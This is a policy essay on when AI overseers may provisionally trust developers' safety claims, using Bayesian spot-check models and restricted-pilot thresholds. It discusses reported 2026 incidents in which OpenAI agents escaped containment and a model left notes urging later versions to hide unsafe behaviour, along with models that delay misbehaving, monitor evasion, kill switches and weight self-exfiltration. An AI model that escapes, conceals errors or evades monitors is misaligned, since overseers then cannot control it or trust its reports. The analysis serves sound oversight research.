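Even challengers who choose some of the tests have to take much of what the developer tells them on trust. They can watch the coding assistant fail to enter a practice network, but they will probably have to ask the company what data it trained the assistant on, whether an engineer has repaired the fault they found last month, and whether customers will get the same version. They could check any one of these answers in a few weeks, but there may be hundreds to check before the panel votes, so the panel has to decide which unchecked answers to use and how much weight to give them. It should trust any unchecked answer it uses only provisionally, which means relying on the answer for a fixed purpose and period, and no longer relying on it if warning signs the panel specified in advance appear.

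### Why some trust is unavoidable

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that most knowledge depends on trusting other people. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Each author had good reasons to believe the result, but many of these were reasons to trust colleagues. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer to an expert than to work a question out for oneself, because a layperson's own answer will usually be worse.

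*The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) argues that we can rely on an expert's word only if the expert is truthful, competent, conscientious, and realistic about the limits of what they know. An engineer who wrongly reports that he has fixed a fault may be lying, may not know how to fix it, or may have skipped the test that would have exposed the failure. He may also have run a poor test and believed the result. An overseer will find this last case the hardest to spot, because the engineer is honest and may be very good at his job.

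The physicists Hardwig describes mostly shared a goal, and other laboratories could try to repeat their work. A developer, by contrast, profits from a release and controls who sees the evidence. Hardwig's argument therefore shows that an overseer has to depend on somebody, but this can often be an outside tester instead of the developer.

### Trust and reliance

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had stayed in bed one day, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them. On Baier's account, people who trust someone count on that person's goodwill and leave themselves open to harm. Shoppers who count on security guards to scare off poisoners have stopped trusting their fellow customers and are relying on fear instead.

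Here, an overseer relies on a developer if it expects truthful reports because a false one would lead to a fine. It trusts the developer if it expects truthful reports because the developer cares about the people at risk. Reliance is usually safer, because an overseer can check fines and logs more easily than motives. But a developer that reports faults only to avoid fines has no reason to mention an odd result that no rule covers, and odd results may matter most when the system is of a new kind.

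Baier also proposed a test for whether a relationship of trust is decent. Roughly, it should survive each side learning what the other is counting on. Suppose an overseer believes a company's reports because the company expects random checks, but the overseer has no staff to carry them out. If the company found out, its reports would become less reliable. An overseer that does check one report in ten can say so and lose nothing, provided it doesn't reveal which reports it will check.

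### Evidence of trustworthiness

Onora O'Neill thinks people should try to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she objected to the aim of rebuilding trust, which politicians and companies often profess, because people who trust the untrustworthy get hurt. To decide whom to trust, people need evidence of whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. That evidence may differ from one matter to another, so an overseer might have good grounds to believe a company's incident reports but poor grounds to believe its estimates of how likely the incidents are to happen again.

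O'Neill also doubts that more paperwork provides this evidence. Targets and audits can push professionals to put good figures ahead of good work, and disclosure doesn't help readers who can't tell whether the information is true. She would rather have professionals answer to informed judges who have the time and independence to look at the work itself. On this view, a chance to question the engineers and check some of their answers is more useful to an overseer than 1,000 pages of documents from the developer.

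### Trust that is meant to improve the developer

People sometimes trust someone partly to make that person more trustworthy. H. J. N. Horsburgh called this "therapeutic trust" in *The Ethics of Trust* (1960). In an example from Richard Holton's *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), a shopkeeper learns that a new employee has a conviction for petty theft and has to decide whether to leave him in charge of the till. The shopkeeper can choose to trust him without yet believing that he will be honest, just as a person can choose to accept a claim without yet believing it.

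Showing trust may work on companies too. Developers that expect punishment for every error will have lawyers vet each sentence before the overseer sees it, while those that expect a fair hearing may admit problems earlier. But an overseer who trusts a developer risks the safety of strangers, whereas the shopkeeper risks his own money.

An overseer can therefore use therapeutic trust when a breach would do little harm, for example by letting a company make the first investigation of a minor incident. It shouldn't use therapeutic trust when a false claim could lead to a disaster. Being lenient about faults that the company admits brings much of the same benefit, and is less risky than assuming the company has repaired them. The overseer's hope that the company will improve also shouldn't affect p, the probability that the system is unsafe. If the evidence gives a 60% chance that a repair works,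 the figure stays at 60% until later checks show that the company's conduct has improved.

### What a reported repair is worth

Suppose that, before hearing from the developer, the panel thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a fault has been fixed. The developer reports "fixed" 95% of the time when this is true, and 50% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the fault is fixed, given the report, is

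0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.74

Now suppose that spot checks and penalties cut false reports from 50% to 5%. The probability rises to about 0.97. It is easier to see why with 100 similar faults, of which the developer has really fixed 60:

| | No checks | Spot checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, and reported as fixed | 57 | 57 |
| Not fixed, but reported as fixed | 20 | 2 |
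| Chance that a reported repair is real | 74% | 97% |

The panel may never examine the fault it is deciding about, and the developer's report may be identical in both columns. Auditing some claims makes the others more credible, so the report is stronger evidence in the second column, where the developer would probably not have made it if it were false.

Checking a fairly small share of reports can deter false ones if the penalty is large. If a false report would let the company launch early and earn an extra $1 million, and the penalty is $20 million, lying loses money on average once the overseer checks more than 1 report in 20. If checks expose only half of the false reports they examine, the overseer has to check more than 1 in 10. Penalties do less to prevent honest mistakes, though they give the company a reason to test its repairs properly before reporting them.

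The panel can also estimate how often reported repairs are real. If it checks 60 at random and finds them all sound, it can use the 3/n rule to say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all reported repairs are false. This holds only if the sample is random and the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones. A company might be scrupulous about small repairs but less so about one that is delaying a launch, so the panel should check the most important claims directly and sample the rest.

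Even 97% may not be enough. If the system is unsafe whenever the fault remains, p is still about 3.4%, well above the illustrative 1% threshold below which accepting a system is better than refusing it. To get p down to 1% from the same starting point, the panel would need a false-report rate of about 1.4%.

### OpenAI's return to frontier training

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described the company's work on stronger monitoring and containment. In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying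 its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the July attack had proved insufficient.

OpenAI said it resumed this training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 23 October, about three weeks after the restart, the company explained its repairs in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, then fixed the weaknesses they found.

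An overseer inside the company would have had to decide how far to believe that these repairs worked, and the obvious starting point is that an earlier set had not. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no prior opinion, if extended to failures, gives a 1 in 3 chance of success after one failure in one attempt. OpenAI's report would raise that chance to about 49% with the example's false-report rate of 50%, and to about 90% with a rate of 5%. These figures are too crude to use as estimates, because the second set of repairs followed much harder testing and drew on the lessons of the first. They do show that the overseer's trust in the reporting matters more after a failure than before one.

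The September failure isn't good evidence that OpenAI was dishonest in August. The company may have wrongly believed that its upgrades would work, which in Hardwig's terms is a problem of competence or self-assessment. OpenAI itself also disclosed the failure. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. An overseer could reasonably believe the company when it reports an incident and still want someone else to test its barriers.

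Press accounts of the restart mention no outside check of the repairs. OpenAI could say that the details were sensitive and that vetting outsiders takes time. But two outside researchers had worked on its premises in July and August and could perhaps have come back. An overseer could have let training resume under close monitoring while they repeated the most important tests, and set a date when training would stop again if they hadn't finished.

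### The METR and Redwood review

Those two researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, non-profit groups that study AI safety. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that from 21 July to 11 August they examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and that their organisations published a summary on 22 October. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

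The review found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since repaired all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified this. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and earlier, so their review did not check the October repairs. Readers could easily think it did, because the groups' summary appeared one day before OpenAI's post about the restart.

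OpenAI's statement about these repairs deserves some trust, because METR may test the system again and would notice if the faults remained. It would deserve more if METR were certain to retest the system and free to announce the result. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. They said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

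Verifying these repairs should take fairly little work, because the reviewers already know how to reproduce each fault. They could probably check in days whether a repair stops the fault, although finding out whether it had created a new one would take longer. An overseer that wanted to rely on OpenAI's statement for more than a few weeks would have little excuse for not asking the reviewers to check.

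### Who gets access under the November agreements

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a research company that studies the internal workings of models.

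| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with code, training data, reasoning records and intermediate versions of agreed models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the company's monitoring | Selected intermediate versions, test records and monitoring records from that run; the two sides were still discussing the second assessment |
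| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Specialists at OpenAI who use Goodfire's own tools on training runs |

These details come from statements by the company and the assessors, many of which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

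#### Who pays

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which predates the November agreement, describes a similar general policy, under which METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them.

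An overseer would want the same information about Apollo and Goodfire before relying on their findings. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence. But even an unpaid assessor can have a reason to please the developer, because it needs the developer's permission to come back.

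#### Who may publish

Apollo will publish two reports, and Transluce controls the wording of its own. OpenAI can ask both organizations to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but both may tell readers how the removals affected those conclusions. These are better terms than METR and Redwood had in the review published in October. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

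Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some of what it learns. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general principles for assessors also call for time to fix problems before publication. That delay is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could use, but an overseer shouldn't have to wait as long as the public does.

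In Transluce's case, the overseer won't have to rely on what the developer says. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so it can rely on the assessment more heavily than a regulator or customer who reads the public version.

#### How much the agreements support

Critics soon pointed out that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages. She values interviews with employees because "they tell you what you're missing". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's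 parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. A narrow assessment can still be good evidence about a narrow claim. If METR finds little misbehaviour in the largest training run, the overseer can use that result as evidence about that run.

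It is hard to tell what the result implies about everything METR didn't examine. Spot checks support unchecked claims only if the developer couldn't predict or choose what the assessor would check. OpenAI has agreed on the models, periods and questions with Apollo in advance, so it can prepare for them. METR's first assessment is closer to a real spot check, because METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run.

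The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that review how a developer ran its own tests from those that use independent methods. Transluce will mainly do the first kind and METR the second, so together they could catch more problems than two assessments of the same kind would. But thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. These agreements therefore give little help to an overseer that relies on a statement such as "our engineers review every alert".

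In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, proposed a scale that would make such differences easier to state. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels. They range from level 1, at which auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, to level 4, at which auditors continuously verify the developer's claims using methods meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

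The November pilots look closer to the bottom of this scale than to the top, since they are short and depend on OpenAI's choices about access. A level is useful to an overseer mainly because it shows how much the auditors took on trust. Hearing only that an outside group reviewed the model leaves the overseer unsure of this, whereas an auditor at the highest level has tried to rule out that the developer was lying. But the levels describe only how thorough an audit was, so an audit at any level can still conclude that a system is dangerous.

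### Signs that should end provisional trust

An overseer should write down what would end its trust before it has a reason to make excuses for the developer. It could reasonably include these signs:

- The developer's own records contradict something it said about safety.
- A fault that the developer reported as fixed comes back, and the developer can't explain why.
- The overseer hears about a serious incident from someone else after the developer had time to report it.
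- The developer refuses a check it had agreed to, or insists on choosing the sample.
- The developer punishes an employee for telling an assessor about a danger.

One false report should usually reduce the panel's trust in a developer substantially. Suppose a careful developer reports 5% of its unrepaired faults as fixed, and a careless one reports 50%. The panel thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer is careful and a 10% chance that it is careless. If the panel finds one unrepaired fault that the developer reported as fixed, its confidence that the developer is careful should fall to about 47%. After a second, it should fall to about 8%.

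Truthful reports of finished repairs can't restore this confidence, because in the example careful and careless developers make them equally often. A careful developer differs from a careless one in admitting when a fault remains. After one false report, the panel would need four such admissions in a row for its confidence to rise back above 90%. An overseer that treats every admitted fault as a reason for suspicion therefore discards its best evidence of the developer's honesty.

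By this reasoning, OpenAI's disclosures since July count in its favour, though less so if outsiders would have discovered the incidents anyway. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in announcing a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. Even if it reported every incident truthfully, 80 of them would be a reason to stop relying on its judgment about containment.

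Other signs are harder to interpret. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, and thezvi worries that this will discourage other employees from talking to assessors. The dismissals may have been justified, so an overseer should ask for the reasons before drawing a conclusion. The gap between Altman's promise and the November terms is also ambiguous, because he may still keep the promise. If the overseer had asked for a date, it would know when to treat the promise as broken.

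When an overseer stops trusting a developer, it should stop using the developer's unchecked claims and work out which of its earlier decisions relied on them. It doesn't have to assume the claims are false. A repair that was 97% likely to be real when the panel thought the developer careful may be only 74% likely to be real once the panel thinks the developer careless. The panel can then check the repair or find an argument that doesn't depend on it.

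### Whether advice from AI systems is independent

Overseers and assessors increasingly ask AI systems to do the checking. OpenAI used its own agents to test its barriers before the October restart. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site, and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, the researchers warned that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

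A poor adviser can still help if its mistakes are independent of the developer's. Suppose the panel is 74% confident that a repair works and asks a model to inspect it. The model approves 90% of working repairs and 20% of failed ones. If its mistakes are independent of the developer's, its approval raises the panel's confidence to about 93%. If the model instead repeats the developer's mistake half the time, it approves 60% of the failed repairs that the developer reported as fixed, and its approval raises the panel's confidence only to about 81%. If it always repeats the mistake, its approval does not raise the panel's confidence.

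A model may repeat a developer's mistakes because it read the developer's explanation before looking at the evidence, or because it learned from the same data as the model it is judging. It might also protect another model. According to UA.News, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This doesn't show that models from the same company will generally protect one another, but an overseer shouldn't treat one model's judgement of the next as independent evidence.

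Clymer and colleagues' deference argument relies on AI advisers to judge whether a system is safe, so it needs evidence that the advisers don't share the system's faults. An overseer can improve its chances of getting a sound judgment by using a model from another company, giving it the raw logs instead of the developer's summary, and hiding known faults in the logs to see how many it finds. The threat of a fine can make a company careful but not a model, so any penalty has to fall on the people who chose the model and vouched for its work.

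An overseer needs much less trust in a model that reports a fault than in one that reports none. If an agent claims to have found a way out of a restricted environment, a human engineer can check the claim by following the same steps, however reliable the agent is in general. The engineer can't check a report of no faults this way, so the overseer has to judge it by how often the agent finds planted faults. Even an agent that finds eight out of ten of those may miss one that another model has deliberately hidden.

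## What conditions make provisional acceptance defensible?

After its spot checks and outside reviews, the panel may still think the coding assistant too likely to be unsafe for a full release. It can then accept the safety case provisionally, for a limited use and period, and set conditions that would end the approval. This lets some customers use the tool while the checking continues. But the restrictions can be so weak that the approval amounts to a full release, so the panel needs to work out how much each one reduces the harm a mistake could do.

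### How much a restriction helps

In the earlier example, the loss from delay (D) was 5 and the loss from an unsafe release (L) was 10,000, so a full release was better than waiting for a conclusive check only when the probability that the release was unsafe (p) was below about 0.05%.

Suppose the overseer instead allows a restricted use while the check goes on. If the system is safe, this recovers a share b of the delay cost. If it is unsafe, restricted use exposes people to a share h of the loss. Compared with waiting, the overseer gains (1 − p) × b × D on average and loses p × h × L. Restricted use is therefore better than waiting when

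p/(1 − p) < (b × D)/(h × L)

The left side is the odds that the system is unsafe. If b is 0.5 and h is 0.01, the right side is 0.025, so restricted use beats waiting when p is below about 2.4%. That is almost 50 times the threshold for a full release. But if even restricted use could cause the whole loss, h is 1 and the threshold falls to about 0.025%. This is stricter than the threshold for a full release, because the public would face all the danger for half the benefit.

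A restriction raises the threshold only if b is larger than h, meaning it must reduce the possible loss proportionally more than the benefit. Admitting fewer customers may not do this. If a million people want the assistant and the company picks 200 at random, the benefit and the danger may both shrink to 0.02% of their full size, which leaves the threshold at 0.05%. The company would do better to choose customers who need the assistant most and could do the least harm with it, or to make sure it can withdraw their access before much harm occurs.

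The panel members who approved the pilot put p between 10% and 40%. With these costs and a b of 0.5, the pilot beats waiting only if h is below about 0.2% when p is 10%, or below about 0.04% when p is 40%. If the pilot is the only way to get better evidence, the panel should compare it with refusal rather than with waiting, and count the evidence as part of the benefit.

### Limited scope

The value of h depends mainly on how much of the loss is within the system's reach, how likely the monitors are to notice a failure, and how much harm happens before somebody stops it. Suppose the scope of the pilot exposes people to 10% of the full loss. The monitors notice 95% of failures, and when they do, the company stops the system after 5% of the harm within that scope has happened. Then h is 0.1 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05), or just under 1%. The table shows what happens to the threshold when one of these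 conditions fails:

| Condition of the safeguards | Share of the loss exposed (h) | Restricted use beats waiting if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works as planned | 0.98% | 2.5% |
| The monitors notice only half of failures | 5.3% | 0.47% |
| The system gets past the limits on its scope | 9.8% | 0.26% |
| Nobody can stop the harm once it starts | 10% | 0.25% |
| All three conditions fail | 100% | 0.025% |

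If a single condition fails, the restrictions can lose most of their benefit, so an overseer should want evidence that each condition holds before it approves the pilot.

Limits on scope can fail because they are written down but not enforced. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the research model that escaped OpenAI's training environment in September reached the internet through a faulty setting in DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. A contract that forbids customers to use the assistant on other people's networks is an even weaker limit. The company should enforce the scope outside the model, for example with a list of networks the assistant can connect to, and have someone try to get around it.

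Scope can also grow without anyone deciding that it should, for example when a product team adds a web browser or a customer connects the assistant to its payroll system. The approval should therefore list the permitted tools as well as the permitted users, and any addition should go back to the overseer.

### Monitoring that can detect the feared failure

Monitoring reduces h only for the failures it can detect. Software that scans the assistant's output for known attack code may miss an assistant that collects passwords one at a time over several weeks. The panel should write down the failure it fears most and ask how the monitors would detect it.

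Limited use sometimes reveals what tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. This is roughly how provisional acceptance should work, though the account is the company's own and covers only failures that somebody noticed.

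The company can measure how well its monitors work by staging failures. If testers stage 60 realistic break-ins at random points and the monitors catch them all, the 3/n rule supports the 95% figure in the example. In October, three American agencies recommended a similar exercise, with people and AI systems attacking the monitors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also suggested planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its permitted area. Staged failures resemble what the testers imagined, so a good score is weaker evidence about a model that has worked out what the monitors look for.

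### A tested way to reverse the decision

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt model output across the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. Monitors send Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all such requests until the service returns.

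Refusing by default is a good design, because an attacker can't keep a model running by disabling the switch. But the 35-second shutdown starts only when someone decides to stop the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a concern. Staff then had up to another 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm before they had to pause the work. Together these steps could take an hour, and Knight Capital's trading error did its damage in less time than that. OpenAI has since shortened the process for some cases by letting its monitors pause some jobs themselves. Work now stops automatically if they detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*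 (2026).

Stopping a system also doesn't undo what it has already done. In Barrett and colleagues' exercise about a robotics company, the coding agent's work might already be inside products that customers owned, so shutting down the agent would leave its code in the robots. The overseer should ask for a plan to recall or repair such work, and should count anything the plan can't fix as harm that happens before the stop.

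Somebody has to test the switch under realistic conditions. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety transparency work until he resigned, has written about an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. This is one critic's account, but a rehearsal would expose that kind of failure. For the pilot, the company could cut off all 200 customers one afternoon without warning its engineers, and time how long the cutoff takes.

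### Triggers for withdrawal

A monitor helps only if people act on its alarms. Once customers are paying, people at the company will be tempted to explain an alarm away, so the overseer should decide what will trigger action before the pilot starts. One rule might be to end the pilot after any confirmed attempt to enter a network without permission.

A trigger that ends the pilot after any alarm would not stay in use for long. If 200 customers together send 20,000 requests a day and the monitors wrongly flag 1 in 10,000, there will be about two false alarms a day. The company would end the pilot on the first day or, more likely, loosen the rule. It could instead suspend one customer's access after an alarm and end the whole pilot only after a confirmed failure. The American agencies also want companies to have shutdown policies for when monitors go down, because the lack of alarms from a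 broken monitor could be mistaken for a sign that the system is safe.

Changes in the model itself should also trigger a review. OpenAI's chief executive and president have proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify the scores the company has published. A trigger that relies on perplexity could miss a large improvement in the assistant's ability to carry out break-ins.

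### An expiry date and someone to finish the work

An expiry date puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the approval lapses unless the evidence arrives in time and the overseer renews it. A review date is weaker. Under EU rules, for instance, OpenAI reconsiders at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. If OpenAI decides that no update is necessary, the model stays in use.

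An expiry date fails as a safeguard when renewal becomes routine. The overseer can prevent this by refusing to renew on the original evidence alone. If the panel approved the pilot for three months so that an outside team could rerun the break-in tests, it should ask for the results before renewing. If they aren't ready, it should require a good reason for the delay and grant only a much shorter extension.

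Someone also has to finish the verification. A developer has less reason to hurry once it has approval, and reviewers may each assume that another team is doing the rest. The approval should make one party responsible for finishing the work and give it access, money, a deadline and a duty to report to the overseer. Regulators in other industries have records of deferred studies, which can help an overseer set a realistic deadline. If nobody is going to finish the verification, the formula for restricted use no longer applies, because it compares the pilot with waiting for verification that will eventually be completed.

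Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows what a suitable task might look like. thezvi quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that hard tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is specific enough to turn out false. An overseer could set a deadline for each one and decide in advance which permissions to withdraw if Apollo can't support it.

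### When nobody can reverse the release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and run it. The developer can't limit or monitor its users, or withdraw it, so h is close to 1 and an expiry date has no effect. The overseer therefore can't accept such a release provisionally. It has to apply the threshold for full release from the start, and should be stricter if publication also increases L.

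Sharing the weights with a few trusted organisations helps less than it seems. If 50 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. With b at 0.5, the threshold is then about 0.06%, hardly better than the threshold for publishing them.

Open weights have benefits, since outside researchers can study the model and customers don't depend on one supplier. A developer can keep most of these benefits if it waits to publish the weights, and waiting is safer because publication can't be undone. It might run the model on its own computers for a year first. But even a year without incidents wouldn't test for one important danger, which is that people who download a model can retrain it to remove its refusals, so the verification would have to include attempts to do that.

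A model could also release itself by copying its weights to an outside computer. The American agencies ask companies to pay particular attention to any channel an agent could use to do this. Even if a company can stop a training run within 35 seconds, the run is reversible only while the weights stay inside the company's systems.

### Safety cases that change during use

A safety case written before the pilot describes what its authors expected. Carlan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers use software to help keep a frontier model's safety case up to date, a method adapted from work on self-driving cars. The developer attaches measurements to the claims in the case. If the assistant's case includes the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts get past the filters, the developer can measure the rate every week with staged attacks. If the rate reaches 3 in 1,000, the software marks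 that claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it.

Measuring a safety case's assumptions shortens the time between a change in the system and a warning about the case. But this only covers the assumptions that somebody thought to measure. The company could also respond to a bad figure by loosening the limit, for example to 5 in 1,000, which would make the case look sound again. The overseer should keep old versions of the case and require the company to get the overseer's consent before loosening a limit.

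Safe operation can also give the overseer a reason to expand the pilot. Bishop and colleagues note that operators of safety-critical systems often introduce them in small numbers to build confidence. Their method shows how much this can help. Suppose the panel starts from its earlier figures (99% confidence in a rate of 1 in a million, and 1 in 100 at worst if that is wrong) and lets the assistant handle more requests at each stage, provided there has been no break-in so far:

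| Stage | New requests | Highest risk per request at the start | Most break-ins to expect during the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | about 1 in 9,900 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3,600 | about 1 in 97,000 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 36,000 | about 1 in 520,000 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 360,000 | about 1 in 915,000 | 0.4 |

If the company allowed all 400,000 requests at once, the same assumptions would give an upper limit of about 40 expected break-ins. Small early stages help because an assistant with a high failure rate will probably fail while few people are using it. The highest risk never falls below the original claim of 1 in a million, no matter how long the record grows.

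### Why a safe record can mislead

The calculation works poorly for very rare harms. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant would cause a disaster once in every 10 million requests on average, and a 95% chance that it would never cause one. A dangerous assistant would still have a 96% chance of handling the 400,000 requests without a disaster, so a clean record lowers the panel's estimate only from 5% to 4.8%. A public service that handled 100 million requests would then have a nearly 5% chance of causing about ten disasters.

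A pilot deployment is even less useful against a model that deliberately delays misbehaving. A model that intends to behave well until it has a million users will behave well with 200. Its record would match a safe model's, so even a long pilot would provide no evidence about this danger. Even if the model had a 10% chance of revealing its intent during the pilot, a clean result would lower an overseer's estimated probability that the model is deceptive only from 5% to about 4.5%. Each successful stage also gives the model more access, which may be what it is waiting for.

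During the pilot, the overseer could create fake opportunities for harm, such as a decoy password that seems to open a hospital's network. This may catch a careless model but not one that recognises the decoy. To justify expansion despite these dangers, the company needs evidence other than the assistant's good behaviour. It might show that the assistant has no route to the systems it would need to cause harm, or that monitors built on a different model catch staged attempts. If it can't, the overseer should keep the pilot small enough that any harm would be tolerable.

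### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for applying safety cases before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

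The most promising parts concern who can challenge a safety case or block a training run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes a process in which someone other than the safety case's author writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and a head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If three reviewers each independently had a 70% chance of spotting a bad case, at least one would veto it about 97% of the time, while a majority would reject it only about 78% of the time. But these leaders work for the same company and face the same launch dates, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

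The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review to move to the next stage. Taken together, the two documents address most of the conditions for provisional acceptance, but an overseer would want to know more about each:

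| Condition | What OpenAI describes | What an overseer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | No live internet access during frontier training | Who must approve each new tool or connection? |
| Monitoring | Live monitors that aim to catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour | How many unfamiliar kinds do they catch in staged tests? |
| Reversal | Control Room, and the ability to roll back a training run | Has anyone outside the team tested them? |
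| Triggers | An automatic pause if staff don't answer a priority alert in time, and a pause if a new problem may invalidate the safety case | Who decides whether a problem is that serious? |
| Expiry | A review before each new stage | When does approval lapse for a model that stays at one stage? |
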